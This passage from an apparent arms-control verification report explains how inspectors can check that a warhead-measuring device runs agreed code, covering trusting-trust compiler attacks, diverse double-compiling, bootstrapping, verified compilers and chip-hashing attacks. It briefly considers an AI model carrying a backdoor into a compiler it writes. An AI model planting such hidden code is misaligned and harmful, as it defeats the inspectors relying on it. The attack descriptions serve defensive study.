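Wheeler knows of at least one real application of diverse double-compiling by other people, to GNU Mes, a small C compiler intended as a starting point for building a whole operating system from source. Its developers compiled it on three Linux distributions with three different major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got the same bytes each time. Wheeler welcomes this but considers the evidence limited, because the three distributions share many components and three of the trusted compilers were versions of GCC. An alteration that GCC had passed down from version to version could have affected all three. The tcc result is therefore more valuable, but he found few details about it.

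Students have since used DDC to detect attacks they wrote themselves. According to Wheeler, Yrjan Skrimstad of the University of Oslo carried out a trusting-trust attack on a compiler for the Go language in 2018 and detected it with DDC, using more than one trusted compiler. In a 2023 master's thesis at KTH in Stockholm, Niklas Rosencrantz did the same for a hypothetical theft of Bitcoin.

The developers of Steel Bank Common Lisp wanted their compiler to come out the same whichever Lisp system built it. They were not thinking of attackers, but differences had led to bugs that were hard to trace. They had to remove many small dependencies on the system doing the building, such as on the order of lists where the language does not fix it. Their experience suggests that a compiler can be made to pass DDC, but that its developers have to do most of the work.

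Wheeler also relays a story that may describe a second complete trusting-trust attack outside a laboratory exercise. Mike Stute, a programmer, wrote online that he had spent 15 days trying to change a program that kept restoring a hidden message. He said the cause was a compiler that a former graduate student had altered. Recompiling the compiler from source did not remove the alteration, which copied itself into the new version and also added a secret password to the login program. The account is one man's recollection, with no independent confirmation. If it is true, a single student can carry out such an attack, and the victims noticed this one only because the hidden message was so annoying.

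### Compilers written by AI models

A team that has no suitable trusted compiler can write one. The new compiler has to compile only one program, and its speed doesn't matter. Even so, writing a compiler that can handle something like GCC used to be a large project for skilled people.

AI models have made writing a compiler much cheaper. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that 16 Claude agents working in parallel had written a C compiler of about 100,000 lines that could compile the Linux kernel. The computing cost about $20,000. The compiler's own assembler and linker were not yet reliable, so he used GCC's in his demonstration.

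The main advantage for an inspector is timing. The team could wait until the host had delivered its compiler and then have a model write a new one. Nobody outside the laboratory would have seen the new compiler, so the host could not have corrupted it in advance. The team could also have several written, in different programming languages, for less than the cost of one expert for a year.

A model may have learned to write compilers partly from GCC's source code, but it could not have picked up a trusting-trust alteration there, because the alteration is absent from the source. The weak point is the step that turns the new compiler's source into an executable. Carlini's agents wrote their compiler in Rust, so the Rust compiler had to translate it, and Wheeler cites a demonstration of the trusting-trust attack in Rust. Having versions of the new compiler in two unrelated languages would reduce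 this risk. So would running it in an interpreter, a program that executes source code directly, if the team gets the interpreter from somewhere else.

The model could also have a backdoor. But to defeat the check, it would have to write the alteration into source code that people can read, and the alteration would have to match the one in the host's compiler byte for byte.

### Using the test between states

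White brought DDC to the attention of arms control specialists in 2006, a year after Wheeler's first paper. He repeated Wheeler's advice to use a very simple trusted compiler because it contains less code to check. He did not work out how two states would divide the task, but the method suits them well.

The host should deliver its compiler, the source code for that compiler and its parent, and the build instructions before the inspector chooses a trusted compiler. To hide a backdoor, the host would then have to corrupt every compiler the inspector might pick, all in the same way, whereas in most security problems the attacker needs to find only one weak spot.

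The host has little reason to object, because stage1 and stage2 stay in the inspector's laboratory and the device still runs code from the host's own compiler. White's objection to tools that alter the host's program therefore does not apply.

The host has a similar concern when the inspector supplies the compiler or the firmware. A corrupted compiler could add code that leaks the spectrum, perhaps by varying how long the lamp takes to light. The host can run the same test with a compiler it trusts, and it doesn't have to reveal which one.

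If both states have to rely on one compiler, each can test it separately. Two honest tests should give the same stage2, so the states can exchange hashes. If one state reports a mismatch and the other does not believe it, the first can hand over its stage2 and keep its trusted compiler secret. Both can then compare that stage2 with the agreed compiler, and any extra code will be in the agreed compiler, which they both already have.

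A manufacturer may refuse to give a foreign government its compiler's source code. Wheeler suggests that a third party trusted by both sides could run the test and publish the hashes. For a treaty, the third party might be a neutral state. Using a publicly available compiler would avoid the problem.

### Building the program together

Two states could also agree on a compiler instead of using the host's, then meet in person and compile the two-lamp program together on a new computer. Each side would leave with a copy of the executable and its hash. Neither side would have sole control over the build, and officials without technical training could understand the process.

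But watching a compiler run doesn't show what it adds. If the agreed compiler contains an alteration, it will insert the 40 bytes in front of both delegations without either noticing. The states would therefore still want to run DDC on the compiler at home before a joint build. The computer used for the build also becomes a target, since one side has to buy it or at least carry it into the room.

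Once the states have agreed on a compiler and each has tested it, each can compile the program in its own laboratory instead of at a joint session, and then they can compare hashes. This gives the same assurance without a shared computer that either side could tamper with, and each team can take as long as it wants. A joint session is probably still worth holding as a ceremony, or to settle a mismatch that the two laboratories cannot explain.

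Agreeing on the compiler early also lets the states choose one that is easy to test. A small compiler with few special features, which several unrelated compilers can translate, would spare them most of the trouble that Wheeler had with GCC. The two-lamp program is about 300 lines long and gains almost nothing from a large compiler's optimisations.

### The compiler's source still needs a reader

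A match shows that the compiler's executable corresponds to its source. If the source contains a backdoor, the executable will too, and DDC will still report a match. Wheeler gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio. In 2016 it was found to be inserting telemetry calls, which collect usage data, into the programs it compiled. DDC could not typically have detected this, because the compiler was doing what Microsoft had written it to do.

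The team therefore has to review the compiler's source, which can be far more work than reviewing the two-lamp program. The compressed source archive of GCC 3.0.4 is 18 million bytes long. The reviewers can narrow the search by looking for code that treats particular input specially, such as comparisons with names or patterns from the lamp program. But as the Underhanded C Contest showed, a skilled programmer can make such code look ordinary.

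A host might not need to add malicious code to the compiler, because an existing bug could be enough. Wheeler describes a 2015 paper by Scott Bauer, Pascal Cuoq and John Regehr, who showed how a compiler bug can turn an innocent-looking change to a program into a backdoor. Their example was sudo, which gives users administrator rights on Unix systems. DDC would pass the compiler because the bug is in its source, and a reviewer reading the program would see nothing wrong. In an inspection, the host writes the lamp program and may also propose the compiler, so it could find a bug first and then write the program to exploit it.

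The inspector can make this much harder by choosing the compiler after the host has frozen the lamp program's source code. If the host insists on its own compiler, the inspectors can also compile the program with a compiler they trust and run both versions on the same spectra. The two executables will differ in their bytes but should always light the same lamp.

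## Relying on less of the compiler

Even with DDC, someone must read the compiler's source, and the team needs a second compiler it has reason to trust. An inspector can reduce both needs by relying on less of the compiler. One way is to build a compiler up from a program small enough to read by hand. Another is to prove mathematically that machine code matches its source. The inspector can also examine the device's machine code directly, whatever compiler produced it.

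### A compiler grown from 357 bytes

A trusting-trust alteration cannot stay hidden if the oldest executable in a compiler's ancestry is short enough for a person to read. Bootstrapping means building everything up from such a seed executable.

According to GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023), more than 22,000 packages in Guix, a free system for building and installing software, are now built up from a single 357-byte program. Linux distributions normally start from a collection of ready-made executables, including a compiler, that everybody takes for granted. Guix's own collection used to total about 250 megabytes, and the project considers that much machine code nearly impossible to inspect.

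The seed is hex0, a program from the stage0 project. It reads a text file of hexadecimal digits and writes the corresponding bytes, ignoring spaces and comments. One line of its own source begins `58 # POP_EAX`. The 58 becomes a single byte, which makes a PC processor fetch a value from the top of its stack, and the rest is a comment. When hex0 processes its own source, it writes a copy of itself. GNU Guix counts the seed as source code because the text and the executable are the same program in two notations. A specialist could check all 357 bytes against the processor manual in a day or so.

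Each later program adds a little convenience, and an earlier one builds it:

| Program | What it adds |
|---|---|
| hex1 and hex2 | Labels, so that a jump can refer to its destination by name |
| M0 | Short names for instructions, as in an ordinary assembler |
| cc_x86 | A compiler for a small part of C |
| M2-Planet | A compiler for a larger part of C |
| Mes | An interpreter for the language Scheme, with a C compiler that runs in it |
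| TinyCC | A nearly complete C compiler, the one on which Wheeler first tried DDC |
| GCC 2.95.3, then 4.9.4 | A full industrial compiler, from which the builders go on to current versions |

The chain passes through old software because newer software is harder to start from. GCC has needed a C++ compiler to build itself since 2013, and the standard C library that goes with it has needed Python since 2018. The software's age is partly an advantage for an inspector, because nobody could have written GCC 2.95.3, which dates from 2001, with a particular new inspection device in mind. But the developers had to patch some of the old programs (TinyCC alone needed 31 patches), and reviewers should read those patches first.

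### What the seed does not cover

In 2023, the first steps of Guix's build were still directed by a 25-megabyte executable, a prebuilt copy of Guile, another Scheme interpreter. It is about 73,000 times the size of the seed. The build also ran on an ordinary Linux kernel compiled elsewhere. Either the executable or the kernel could in principle alter a file during the build.

The live-bootstrap project tries to remove the ready-made kernel too. It starts the computer with a tiny kernel written in the same hexadecimal notation as hex0, uses that to build the early compilers, then builds and starts a small kernel called Fiwix, and finally builds Linux. According to chat messages in GNU Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026), the first kernel can't properly run several programs at once. Until Linux starts, the display is the only hardware that programs can use, and everything else happens in memory.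 Somebody also has to prepare the starting files on another computer, which live-bootstrap lists as "a currently unsolved problem".

Linuxiac's *GNU Guix 1.5 Brings Plasma 6.5, GNOME 46, Rootless Mode, and More* reports that Guix 1.5 builds compilers for two more languages, Zig and Mono's C#, entirely from source and further reduces the amount of ready-made code. In 2023 the full chain covered only Intel-type processors, though Janneke Nieuwenhuizen, who develops Mes, had already reported a version for 64-bit Arm processors that starts from 526 bytes. RISC-V, an open processor design, took longer because GCC supported it only in versions that need C++, and a developer had to add the support to an older GCC.

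Few people do this work. One release of Mes, which Nieuwenhuizen announced in 2024, contained 57 changes by five people over 26 weeks. The early stages are short enough for a state's own specialists to read. Mes's interpreter, for example, is about 5,000 lines of simple C.

By building each stage from the seed and the published source, an inspector gets a compiler that has inherited nothing from an unknown earlier compiler. The team can use it to compile the two-lamp program or as the trusted compiler in DDC. The inspector must still trust the processor, the kernel and all of that source code, and GCC alone is far too large for a treaty team to read in full. For a 300-line program, the team could stop at M2-Planet or TinyCC without building GCC, if these compilers can generate code for the device's processor. The host's programmers would then have to write in simple C, which the PNNL guidelines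 encourage anyway.

### Compilers that come with a proof

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its output preserves the meaning of the source. Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed it at Inria, the French computer science institute, and a proof checker called Rocq, formerly Coq, verifies each step of the proof. The proof covers any program that CompCert accepts and that never does anything C leaves undefined, such as writing past the end of a list. The machine code for such a program can behave only in ways the source allows, where behaviour means the program's inputs and outputs and whether it stops. Lighting a lamp is an output, so if CompCert works as its proof describes, it can't insert the 40 bytes that turn the lamp green after a long button press.

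Proving the two-lamp program correct is separate from proving the compiler correct, and concerns only one source program and its specification. The source proof can also establish that the program never does anything undefined, which the CompCert theorem requires. Without that, a host could deliberately write an undefined operation into the program, and the theorem would no longer apply.

Test results support the proof. In 2011, Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr of the University of Utah reported finding more than 325 bugs in C compilers by compiling randomly generated programs. The few cases of wrong code from CompCert came from parts that the proof did not cover. After CompCert's developers fixed those bugs, the researchers found no more wrong code in about six years of processor time. MTU, a German engine maker, has used CompCert for the controllers of emergency diesel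 generators at nuclear power plants.

The proof covers CompCert as its developers wrote it in Rocq's language. To run it, they translate that code automatically into OCaml, another programming language, and the OCaml compiler produces the executable. A corrupted OCaml compiler could therefore plant an alteration in CompCert. This gap narrowed in 2022, when Nathanaëlle Courant, Julien Lepiller and Gabriel Scherer used DDC to show that the ready-made executable people use to build OCaml 4.07 contained no trusting-trust alteration.

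CompCert's proof also does not cover the ordinary assembler and linker that process its output. Attackers have used the linking step, as in XcodeGhost and Induc.

A correct translation can still harm the host. White describes a function in Microsoft's Internet Explorer that stored a password in memory and overwrote it with zeros when it had finished. The compiler removed the overwriting because nothing would read those zeros, so the password stayed in memory. An inspection device should likewise overwrite the warhead's spectrum with zeros after using it. A compiler can remove that step without changing any output, so a theorem about outputs doesn't rule this out. CompCert's theorem also doesn't cover how long the program takes, and a varying delay before the lamp lights could leak information about the spectrum. The host should have its own people check the finished machine code for both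 problems.

CakeML, a compiler for a language in the ML family, goes further than CompCert. Its developers ran the compiler on its own source code inside a proof assistant, HOL4, and got a theorem about the resulting machine code. The proof therefore covers the compiler's executable as well as its algorithm, and no outside compiler can add anything to that executable. Users must still trust HOL4, the mathematical description of the processor, and a small amount of unproved code that connects a program to the operating system. HOL4 is itself a compiled program, but to exploit that, an attacker would have to make it accept a false theorem about one particular compiler, which looks much harder than adding 40 bytes to a lamp program.

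CakeML suits the device less well because programs in the standard CakeML language manage memory automatically, which takes extra machine code that the two-lamp device doesn't need. CompCert can compile code for small Arm and RISC-V processors but not for 8-bit chips like the one in the British-Norwegian prototype.

### Proving one executable

Proving a whole compiler correct is more than an inspector needs, because the inspector cares about one program. Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein showed in 2013 that it is possible to prove a single finished executable against its source. They took the seL4 kernel, whose C source already had a proof, and compiled it with an ordinary, unmodified GCC. Then they worked on the result:

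1. A tool translated the machine code into mathematical functions, using a detailed model of what each Arm instruction does, and proved each translation correct.
2. Another tool translated the C source into the same kind of functions.
3. For each pair of functions, automatic solvers searched for a proof that the machine code did only what the C code allowed.

The method worked at GCC's lowest optimisation level for all the functions covered by the earlier source proof, about 9,500 lines of C, and at the next level up for most of them.

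The inspector no longer has to trust GCC. If an altered GCC had put a switch into one of these functions, the solvers would have found an input for which the two versions differ, or at least would have failed to find a proof. The inspector doesn't need GCC's source, a second compiler, or a record of which compilers GCC was built with. The assembler and linker don't have to be trusted either, because the tool starts from the finished file. The inspector still has to trust the model of the processor, the interpretation of C, and the solvers and translation tools.

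Sewell and colleagues left out seL4's assembly-language routines and the instructions that control hardware directly. These are a small fraction of a kernel's code, but in the two-lamp device they include the instructions that read the start button and light the lamp, and a switch would need both. The device might contain only 20 or 30 instructions that touch hardware, so a person can check every one, along with the start-up code that runs before the main program.

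Like a matching rebuild, a proof of this kind can't detect anything that was wrong in the source.

### Reading the machine code

The inspector could also have people read the machine code. White hoped this would reduce the need to check the compiler, but that depends on analysing the machine code together with the source, because each contains information the other lacks. Source code has names and types, and it groups related data together. Compilation removes most of this and leaves one long row of numbered memory cells. But the machine code shows changes the compiler made that are not in the source, such as removing the step that erased the password. In 2006, White thought the leading disassembler was useful but did not see how to recover meaningful data from its output.

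A host could hide instructions from a disassembler by placing them inside other instructions. The 6502, a simple processor from the 1970s, has instructions of one, two or three bytes. If it starts at the first of the bytes 2C A9 00, it tests a memory location and moves on, with almost no effect. If a jump lands on the second byte, it loads zero into its main register. Programmers of the time used this trick to save space. A disassembler that reads straight through lists only the harmless version.

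The inspector can prevent this with a coding rule that every jump must land where the listing shows the start of an instruction. A short program can check every jump with a fixed destination, and the rules can forbid jumps to addresses calculated at run time. The rules should also forbid code that overwrites its own instructions, as the PNNL guidelines already do.

The disassembler could hide an alteration, as Thompson's did. For a simple processor, each side can write its own. The 6502 has 151 documented instruction codes, so a disassembler for it is mainly a table of those codes, and a programmer could write one in a day. If a byte where an instruction should start is not in the table, that is a reason to reject the program.

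### AI models and hidden backdoors

Grabowski and colleagues tested whether AI models could find backdoors in machine code, under harder conditions than a treaty would set. They took open-source server programs, added backdoors by hand, and compiled them. The models got the executables and free disassembly tools, but no source code or symbol names. To pass most tasks, a model had to give the address of the function that contained the backdoor. The researchers made little effort to hide the backdoors and thought a skilled person could have found them fairly easily.

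The results, which Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* lists by the date each model came out, rose quickly:

| Model | Released | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | 44% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest effort setting | December 2025 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 49% |

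These models each set a record, but results across the full list are much less consistent. GPT-5.2-Codex found only 9 percent without the highest effort setting, and GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company, found 18 percent with it. Stronger models have come out since, so 49 percent is probably too low an estimate of what an inspector could achieve today, though it is unclear by how much.

In one test, the planted code took a field from a network message and ran it as a command. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and the command in it, but classified the command as a normal feature of the program without checking where its text came from. A model could easily make the same mistake with a hidden switch in a detector, because the device lights a green lamp as part of its normal work. An inspector should therefore ask the model directly what causes the lamp to light.

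Across all the models, 28 percent of the tests on clean files produced a false alarm, though GPT-5.2-Codex at its highest setting raised none. Grabowski and colleagues want a rate below 0.001 percent for ordinary malware detection, where almost every file is clean. An inspector with one small program can tolerate a far higher rate because an expert can check each alarm in minutes, so the missed half of the backdoors is more worrying.

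The files in these tests were often around 40 megabytes, with hundreds or thousands of functions, and the models often spent effort on harmless libraries. A detector program of 4,000 bytes is 10,000 times smaller and fits into a model's working memory many times over. The inspector also has the source code and can look for instructions that no line of it accounts for. Checking such a program looks much easier, but the tests did not measure this.

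### Circuits that a file defines

Some detectors do part of their work on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of many small logic blocks. A file called the bitstream sets what each block does and how the blocks connect. Designers describe the circuit in a special language, and a chain of tools turns that description into basic logic, assigns the logic to particular blocks, plans the connections and writes the bitstream. These tools do for a circuit what a compiler does for a program, so a corrupted tool could add a switch in the same way.

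*Framework for Evaluating Authentication Methods for Treaty-Related Processor Systems* (Brotz and Hymel, 2016) observes that the processor often seems the hardest part of a device to authenticate. With colleagues from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, Brotz and Hymel compared the cost and unneeded functions of three options: a general-purpose processor, which is cheap but can do far more than the device requires; a custom chip with only the agreed functions, which is expensive to develop; and an FPGA. For any of these, *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016) proposes that the inspector check each step from the requirements to the finished system, as with software, and make sure that nothing alters the system while it operates.

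For an FPGA, the intermediate steps can be easier to check than a compiler's. Chip designers routinely use software to prove that a circuit is equivalent before and after a tool processes it. The last step is harder to check because many manufacturers keep the bitstream format secret, and an inspector who can't interpret the file can only compare it with another copy. According to *FPGA Authentication Methods*, a later Sandia document on the same problem, its conclusions will probably also hold when the host has to gain trust in equipment that the inspector supplied.

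An open toolchain avoids the secret format. Somlo (2019), in *Field Stripping a Weapons System*, planned an entire computer on an FPGA for which volunteers had written free tools, including one for the bitstream. He would first use DDC to get a clean C compiler on an ordinary PC, then use that compiler to build the FPGA tools, the bitstream and a Linux system for the new computer. That computer could then rebuild everything, including its own circuit, without outside help. In 2019 he could show Linux starting on it.

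Somlo also argued that FPGAs reduce the danger from a dishonest chip factory. His slides don't explain why, but a factory that makes blank FPGAs doesn't know what circuit a customer will load, so it has little to aim a backdoor at. This is the fragility objection again, and here it favours the inspector, unless the host is the customer and can tell the factory about the circuit in advance.

His computer runs Linux, so its source code is very large, and he described analyzing it as future work. The two-lamp device needs only a counter, some arithmetic and two outputs, so its circuit could be quite small.

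### Debian against 4,000 bytes

A device's hardware and software determine how much of this work is possible. The Princeton group's two prototypes do nearly the same job with very different amounts of code. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, by Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser, describes the earlier one, IBX, which they built around a small modern computer board. Kütt and Glaser's later device, IBX II, uses the 6502 processor.

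| | IBX | IBX II |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Two Arm cores at 866 MHz, with an FPGA | One 6502 at 1 MHz, with 4,237 transistors |
| Memory | 512 megabytes | The program needs under 1,500 bytes beyond its own code |
| Underlying software | A modified Debian Linux | The built-in software of an Apple IIe home computer |
| Measuring software | Python scripts, a small C++ program and the manufacturer's FPGA modules | About 4,000 bytes, written in assembly language |

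The test that decides whether two spectra match takes about five lines of Python in the IBX. Running them requires the Python interpreter (several hundred thousand lines of C), its libraries, and the Linux kernel. The kernel had about 20 million lines in 2016, although a build for one board uses only a fraction of them. Even a Debian system trimmed to 200 megabytes would be 50,000 times the size of the whole IBX II program, and no team is going to read that much code. Kütt and colleagues meant the IBX as a cheap platform for trying out ideas, not for real inspections, and suggested that a later version could move most or all of the work into the FPGA.

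At an average of two bytes per instruction, 4,000 bytes is about 2,000 instructions. A specialist who reads 50 an hour would finish in a 40-hour week, and several could do it independently. The 6502 has only 56 kinds of instruction (Kütt and Glaser 2017, *Vintage Verification*), so there is little to learn first. The Apple's built-in software adds about 16,000 bytes, but Kütt and Glaser also suggest a purpose-built computer with just the processor and some memory, which wouldn't need that software.

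The programmers wrote IBX II in assembly language, so it needed an assembler but no compiler. The assembler translates each line into one instruction, so a reader can check the translation with a printed table. However, assembly language is harder to review than C. Reviewers lose the names and types that help them see what a program is for, and the proof methods for C source no longer apply directly.

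The long-press switch took 40 bytes, and a 1 MHz processor can easily time a button press. Kütt and Glaser therefore go too far in arguing that so little processing power makes usable hidden switches extremely difficult to implement. The benefit of such a small system is that 40 unexplained bytes stand out among 4,000.

A sensible plan for the two-lamp device would be to write the program in simple C for a small processor, keep the executable to a few thousand bytes, and have specialists from each side check all of it against the source. A proof of the executable could replace most of that checking if the tools support the processor. DDC remains the better choice when the states can't avoid a large compiler and a large program.

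| Method | Effort | What the inspector still trusts | Fit for a small device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | Low to repeat a published chain, high to read all its source | The source of every stage, the kernel that runs the early steps, and the computer | Good if the team stops at an early, simple compiler |
| Proof of the compiler | Years to develop, but an ordinary computer can recheck the proof | The proof checker, the processor model and, for CompCert, the OCaml compiler, assembler and linker | Good on Arm or RISC-V, but not available for 8-bit chips |
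| Proof of one executable | Moderate for a short program, but it needs specialists | The solvers, the processor model, and a person's reading of the instructions that control hardware | Very good where the tools support the processor |
| Reading the machine code | About a week per reader for 4,000 bytes, hopeless for a Linux system | The readers' skill and a simple disassembler | Very good |
| DDC | Days if the host recorded its build exactly, months if it did not | The compiler's source, and that the second compiler is not corrupted in the same way | Good, though reviewing the compiler may take far longer than reviewing the device |

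## Confirming that the agreed code is in the device

By the time the inspectors travel, the two states have a golden copy of the two-lamp program, which the inspector's team has rebuilt from the reviewed source. The program fills 6,000 bytes of an 8,192-byte memory chip. That chip is inside the device, which the host has had at its site for months. The team must check whether the chip holds the golden copy.

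The direct way is to pull the chip from its socket, put it in a reader and compare its contents byte by byte with the golden copy. This takes a minute, but the host will not want the inspector's reader near a device that measures warheads, and a reader from the host could display the golden copy whatever chip is in it. The inspector can instead test the chip inside the device, or take other chips from the same batch home and read them there.

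### A hash that depends on the inspector's number

PNNL built a tool for the first approach. With it, the device hashes its own memory and displays the result. *Implementation of the AES as a Hash Function for Confirming the Identity* (Hansen, Bass and colleagues, 2003) describes the tool as suited to inspections where time is short and the inspector can only type on a keypad and read a screen.

A plain hash is not enough, because a host that alters the program can also store the golden copy's 32-byte hash and have the device display it on request. Appel and Greenhalgh, in *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing*, make the same objection to hash checks on voting machines, that anyone who can corrupt the vote-counting software can probably corrupt the program that reports its hash.

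PNNL's solution is a seeded hash. The inspector chooses a number, the seed, and types it into the device, which hashes it together with the memory. Each seed gives a completely different result, so a result stored for one seed is wrong for another. A 128-bit seed has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many for a device to store a result for each. The inspector copies the displayed result onto paper and compares it with the result for the same seed from a duplicate system that the team has already checked. The team can make this comparison after returning to its own quarters.

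The seed has to enter the calculation first. Most hash functions work through a file in blocks and carry a short intermediate result from one block to the next. If the seed came last, an altered device could store the intermediate result for the golden copy and finish the calculation with whatever seed the inspector typed. The PNNL tool avoids this by using the seed as the key to encrypt the first 16 bytes of memory with AES, a standard encryption method. It then uses the encrypted bytes as the key for the next 16, and so on through memory. The last result is the hash.

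The host must also not know the seed in advance. AES is as easy to run backwards as forwards, so a host that knew the seed could alter the program and then calculate 16 bytes of filler that restore the expected hash for that seed only. PNNL's design is therefore sound if the inspector generates the seed at the site by rolling a die 50 times, which gives enough randomness, but it fails if the host sees the seed the day before. A seeded version of SHA-256 would not have this weakness.

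The two-lamp device has no keypad or screen, and its information barrier is a good reason not to add them. Geelhood and colleagues suggest temporarily connecting a terminal through a serial port. The program would accept only enough bytes for the seed, and the team would unplug the terminal before any classified measurement. They warn that a terminal supplied by the host could run a script that displays false results, and they list whether this extra input and output would be acceptable among the unresolved issues.

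### Spare memory

A seeded hash shows that the device has access to every byte of the golden copy, but not that the device runs that copy.

The two-lamp chip has 2,192 unused bytes. A host could put the 40-byte switch there and redirect one three-byte jump in the program to it. The host would also alter the hash routine to use the original value of each changed byte, saved elsewhere in the spare memory, and to treat the area holding the switch as blank. The whole alteration might take a few hundred bytes, and the displayed hash would be correct for every seed.

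Geelhood and colleagues prefer the hash in the field because a correct result requires both the right algorithm and the right data, which they say reduces the danger from a compromised comparison computer. Their argument holds for a computer that has only a stored answer, but a compromised computer with room for its own golden copy has both.

The simplest remedy is to leave no spare memory in the device. The PNNL guidelines recommend choosing memory chips of the right size and disabling the address lines that lead to unused sections. If some space remains, the two states can fill it with random numbers agreed on beforehand and hash the contents of the whole chip. To make room for the switch, an altered device would then have to overwrite some of the bytes it needs to calculate the hash.

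A host could still make room by compressing the program, since machine code compresses even though random numbers do not. If the program shrinks from 6,000 bytes to 5,000, the host gains 1,000 bytes for the switch and a routine that unpacks the original during the hash. The unpacking takes extra time, which the inspector may be able to measure.

The guidelines specify a different filler, a value that nobody can overwrite without first erasing a whole block of memory. In most such chips that value is zero, because writing can turn a one into a zero but not the reverse. Zeros prevent the host from adding code to a chip after the inspector has checked it. They do little against a chip that the host altered from the start, because the altered hash routine can include the zeros in its calculation without storing them. Random filler works better with a seeded hash, but zeros are enough if the inspector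 reads the chip directly.

The hash also has to cover all memory in the device that keeps its contents without power. Hansen and colleagues require a map of all the memory that should stay unchanged while the device works. Their tool replaces changing values with an agreed constant, or skips the area if it is large. Each skipped area could hold a copy, so the inspector should want few of them.

### Code that runs from read-only memory

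Many computers copy a program from storage into working memory and run the copy. A hash of the storage chip then does not verify the running code, because a program that loads earlier could have altered the copy. Geelhood and colleagues therefore prefer "execution in place", in which the processor takes each instruction directly from the chip that the inspector has checked. Some small processors cannot run instructions from working memory, so they do not have this problem.

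The guidelines also call for the program to be stored on a one-time programmable chip instead of a disk or rewritable memory. If the design uses a rewritable chip, it should be impossible to rewrite while it is in the device. For example, some chips accept new contents only when one line carries a much higher voltage than normal, and an inspector can see from the circuit board whether anything could supply that voltage. Designers can often block a chip from being read out, to protect trade secrets. The guidelines instead call for a setting that disables rewriting but still allows reading.

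A device built around a PC-type processor has more code to check, including the BIOS, the built-in software that starts the computer. The guidelines suggest storing a reference image of the BIOS on the main program chip, so that the program can compare the BIOS with it bit by bit at each startup. This check is weak because the BIOS runs before the program that does the checking. A two-lamp device with a simple processor can avoid this problem by keeping all its code on one chip.

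### Timing the answer

Computer scientists have tried to detect a cheating hash routine by timing it. Arvind Seshadri, Adrian Perrig, Leendert van Doorn and Pradeep Khosla published the best-known method, SWATT, in 2004, for small 8-bit processors of the kind an inspection device might use. The device reads its memory in a random order determined by the inspector's seed and has to return the result within a fixed time.

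The random order is essential because any step might land on a changed byte, so an altered routine has to test the address at every step. If the device read its memory from beginning to end, the changed bytes would come up at a predictable point, and the altered routine could handle them separately with almost no extra computation.

If each step takes 23 clock cycles and the test adds three, 800,000 steps at 1 MHz take 18.4 seconds on an unaltered device and 20.8 seconds on an altered one. An inspector can measure the difference with a stopwatch. The unaltered routine must already be as fast as possible, or the host could speed it up and use the saved time for the test.

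In 2009, Claude Castelluccia, Aurélien Francillon, Daniele Perito and Claudio Soriente published two general attacks on checks of this kind. One compressed the legitimate program to make room for malicious code. The other moved the malicious code out of program memory before the check and put it back afterwards. One-time memory stops the second attack, because the device cannot rewrite its own program.

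SWATT also assumes that the inspector knows the hardware exactly and that the device gets no outside help. It was meant for devices such as an infected sensor, where the intruder could change the software but not the circuit board. A host can change both. It could fit a slightly faster clock, since 1.13 MHz is enough to hide the three extra cycles. It could also hide a second processor in the box, or connect to one by radio, and have it calculate the answer from a golden copy and return it at the right moment. The timing is therefore evidence only if the team has already examined the circuit board and the shielding. If it has, the check takes little effort and is worth doing, but it is a poor substitute for reading the chip.

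### Drawing chips at random

In the second approach, the host delivers several identical chips, and the inspector picks one at random for the device and others to take home, so the device does not have to report anything. Kouzes and colleagues consider random selection perhaps the most powerful tool for authenticating measurement systems, and one of the easiest to use. It also works for circuit boards or whole devices.

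The host has to finish its private examination of the chips before the draw. From then on, it must not be alone with any of them, because it could swap an altered chip for a clean one or the reverse. The chips that go home have never been in a device that measured a warhead, so the host has little reason to keep them.

Suppose the host delivers n chips and has altered k of them. The inspector draws one chip for use and m for private comparison. The host succeeds if the chip in the device is altered and all the chips that go home are clean. The probability is

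(k/n) × C(n−k, m) / C(n−1, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The first factor is the chance of drawing an altered chip for the device. That leaves n−1 chips, of which n−k are clean, and the second factor is the chance that all m chips come from the clean ones.

With ten chips, the results are as follows:

| Altered chips (k) | Host succeeds, one chip taken home | Host succeeds, three taken home | Team takes home an altered chip, out of three |
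|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 17.8% | 13.3% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 23.3% | 12.5% | 70.8% |
| 4 | 26.7% | 9.5% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 27.8% | 6.0% | 91.7% |

If the inspector takes one chip home, the host's best choice is to alter five, which gives it a 27.8 percent chance of success. If the inspector takes three, the host's best choice is to alter two, and its chance falls to 13.3 percent. In that case, the inspector is four times as likely to take home an altered chip as the host is to succeed. An altered chip is also much stronger evidence than a suspicious line in the source code, because a faulty chip might have a few wrong bits but not 40 working bytes that turn on a green lamp.

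A 13.3 percent chance of success is uncomfortably high. If the host can recognise its altered chips, it knows after the draw whether one is in the device, and it can choose to present fake warheads only if one is. The host's main risk is that the inspector will catch it.

If the host alters just one chip out of ten, it has a 10 percent chance of success even if the inspector takes home the other nine. Reducing the host's chance much further requires both a larger set of chips and more chips taken home. With 100 chips and three taken home, the host's best chance is about 11 percent, and with nine taken home it is about 4 percent. Memory chips are cheap enough for this. Circuit boards and detectors cost more, and Geelhood and colleagues warn that random selection uses up many spares.

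Repeated draws also help. If the host brings ten new chips to each of five inspections and the inspector takes three home each time, the chance that the device contains an altered chip every time and the inspector never takes one home is about 1 in 24,000.

The states could close the remaining gap by letting the inspector take the used chip home after the last measurement. The host will worry that the chip has recorded something about the warhead, but it can read the chip first. If the contents match the golden copy exactly, they contain no secrets, though the host would still have to satisfy itself that the chip has no hidden storage. The inspector would discover a swapped chip too late to stop that inspection, but a host that expected the swap to be discovered would have far less reason to attempt it.

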